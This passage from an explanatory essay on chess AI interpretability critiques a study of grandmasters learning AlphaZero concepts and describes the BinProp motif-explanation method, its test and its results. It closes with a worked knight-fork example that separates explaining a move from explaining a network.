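Chance could also explain the failures. The four players together solved 25% of the puzzles before training and 47% afterwards. Even if every concept raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle by that much, comparing four puzzles with four others would show no improvement about 38% of the time, or for about five of 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues also found no improvement for five, so a lack of improvement on one concept is hardly any evidence that people can't learn it.

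### How much the scores can support

All four players improved. If training had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve in about one in 16 such studies. Schut and colleagues report stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this standard error is inconsistent with their other figures. The 13 changes in puzzles solved are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight gains, three zeros and two losses, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. That puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it has so few participants.

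The change of puzzles adds more uncertainty. A random split avoids deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles in each set, one set can easily be harder. Having half the players solve the sets in reverse order would balance this. Schut and colleagues couldn't do so because they gave each grandmaster different concepts. This let them try more concepts, but it meant they couldn't compare two players on the same one.

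The study also lacks a group that learned from unrelated AlphaZero positions. The earlier experiment with student networks included such a control, which mattered because some of the improvement carried over to random positions. The grandmasters may similarly have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players already search for such moves routinely. The study could have tested this without recruiting more players by giving each one a few puzzles on untrained concepts before and after training. Similar gains on those puzzles would point to a general change in approach.

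Finally, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. A different move of equal strength would count as a mistake, and a player could score higher by learning which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, without playing any better. Measuring how much each answer reduces the expected result, preferably with a second engine, would help show whether players had improved or only learned to match AlphaZero.

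### Testing whether an explanation carries over

Grandmasters have little time, so researchers also need an automatic test of explanations. Press and Golubev (2026) introduce one in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, along with BinProp, a method for producing the explanations. To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, they look for properties that are present after the better move and absent after the weaker one. Each property, or motif, is a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for a board.

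Their chess test has 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move is worth an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns and the alternative is at least 0.75 pawns worse. From these positions, the researchers follow many plausible continuations and collect three groups of later boards:

- Positives follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives share a line with a positive until the last two plies, when the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage.

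A language model sees four positives and four negatives. The researchers then test its motif on eight unseen boards from each group:

score = min(accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

The nearby negatives rule out explanations based on incidental details. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the better move and false after the other. But the pawn is still on d6 in nearby positions where the advantage is gone, so it can't be the reason for the advantage. A motif that correctly classifies every positive and negative but only one of the eight nearby negatives scores 0.125.

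When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, the models mostly gave rules of this kind. One rule, which scored zero, required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5.

### How BinProp finds its motifs

BinProp first builds a library of general motifs, using 100,000 positions where the side to move is clearly better and 100,000 where it is clearly worse. A language model proposes one motif at a time for 100 steps, and a program measures

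Δ = share of winning positions with the motif − share of losing positions with it

For example, being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so the difference, Δ, is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ exceeds one percentage point and it doesn't overlap too much with an existing motif. If it overlaps too much, it can replace the older motif only if its Δ is higher.

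To explain a particular move, BinProp checks how often each motif is true on the four positives and false on the four negatives. The lower of these two rates is the motif's fit. BinProp ranks the motifs by Δ × fit and selects up to three. A script then records the facts that made the code return "true", such as which pieces attack squares near the king, and a language model turns them into readable sentences.

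The average scores across the eight language models were:

| Game | Direct prompting | BinProp | Models with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.08 | 0.24 | 8 of 8 |
| Go | 0.15 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Draughts | 0.35 | 0.44 | 7 of 8 |
| Shogi | 0.24 | 0.31 | 8 of 8 |

In chess, Anthropic's Fable 5 gained the most, rising from 0.031 to 0.296. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the least, at 0.042, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Fable 5 was the exception in draughts, where its score fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

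These gains are easier to interpret than the scores. A function that returned "true" or "false" at random for each board would average about 0.35 on this test, higher than any model's BinProp score in chess. Real motifs can score lower than this because boards from the same starting position are so similar that a motif is often true on all of them or false on all of them, and either result scores zero. A low average therefore doesn't mean that every motif is poor, but a score of 0.3 alone isn't evidence that a motif explains anything. Press and Golubev could make the scores more informative by reporting this random baseline beside them.

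Their other tests provide some independent support. They fitted simple position evaluators to sets of ten motifs. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. Where the players were unanimous, the figure was 74.6%, but the interval still included 50%. Two players judging the same question agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests that people want different things from an explanation.

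It is less clear which parts of BinProp produce the gains. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed each motif without feedback or earlier proposals. When Press and Golubev chose at random among the motifs that fitted the example boards, scores barely changed for the four models they tested. When they ignored the fit and chose by Δ alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. Comparing the two continuations therefore matters much more than the exact ranking formula.

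The test also excludes forced mates and uses only quiet boards, where neither king is in check and no immediate material tactic is visible. Its motifs describe the positions that a line reaches, so they can explain what the player gains from a plan but not the forcing sequence that gets there, which an explanation of a tactic must also include.

### Explaining the move or explaining the network

BinProp doesn't read a policy's activations, so it can't show what a network used to choose a move. It would give the same explanation for two networks that chose the same move, even if one represented the whole line and the other recognised a familiar shape. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

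An explanation can therefore be correct about the move but false about the network. The reverse is also possible. Leela's preference for safety helps explain why it rejects some winning sacrifices, but it is a bad reason to reject them. Researchers can check an explanation of a move by changing the board or following other lines, but they have to change the network's activations to check an explanation of the network.

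Press and Golubev also tested Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, an earlier method that does use a network's internals. It ranks 21 concept probes on Leela and gives the top five to a language model, which writes the commentary. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 0.051, against BinProp's 0.296. But the score is higher when motifs match Stockfish's evaluations, so the gap doesn't show that BinProp explains Leela better. The commentary also had to be converted into code, and it scored zero if the conversion failed.

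Researchers could combine the two approaches, because BinProp's motifs are code and can serve as labels for a probe. Suppose a motif explains a move by showing that the opponent's bishop ends up trapped. A researcher could test whether the policy's activations in the starting position predict the trapped bishop better than the board and first move do. If they did, the researcher could change the part of the activations that predicts the trapped bishop to see whether the policy uses it.

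### The knight fork at three levels

The earlier fork positions, with White's knight on d5 and Black's king on e8 and rook on a8, differ only in whether Black's bishop stands on a3 or a5. A full explanation of Nc7+ covers the feature, the line and the reason for the move:

| Level | Bishop on a3 | Bishop on a5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A knight on c7 attacks the king and rook, and nothing can capture it | A knight on c7 attacks the king and rook, but the bishop can capture it |
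| Line | Nc7+ Kd8, Nxa8 wins the rook, and so does Nxa8 after any other king move | Nc7+ Bxc7 loses the knight for nothing |
| Reason | Nc7+ removes the piece Black needs to win | Nc7+ gives away White's last piece, so a quiet move is better |

A beginner may need only the first row, and code can check it without trying any moves. The second row explains why the same fork succeeds in one position and fails in the other, so it has to cover all five king moves in the first position.

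The third row depends on what happens if White plays something else. If the bishop is on a3 and White plays Kg2, Black can reply Kd8, which guards c7 and prevents the fork. White then has a knight against a rook and bishop, which is normally lost. If White instead plays Nc7+ and Nxa8, Black may trap the knight in the corner and capture it, but a king and bishop can't checkmate a lone king, so the game is a draw. "It wins a rook" is true but incomplete, since White may lose the knight in return and the real gain is a draw instead of a loss.

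All of this explains the move, and it would be equally true if no network had ever evaluated the position. Even if patching the activations on a8 showed that a policy uses the capture of the rook, the policy might not represent the draw, because one that simply favors winning rooks would choose the same move. The value output offers a better test. With a black pawn added on g7, the fork still wins the rook, but Black keeps winning chances afterwards, so the network should rate the position after Nxa8 lower for White.
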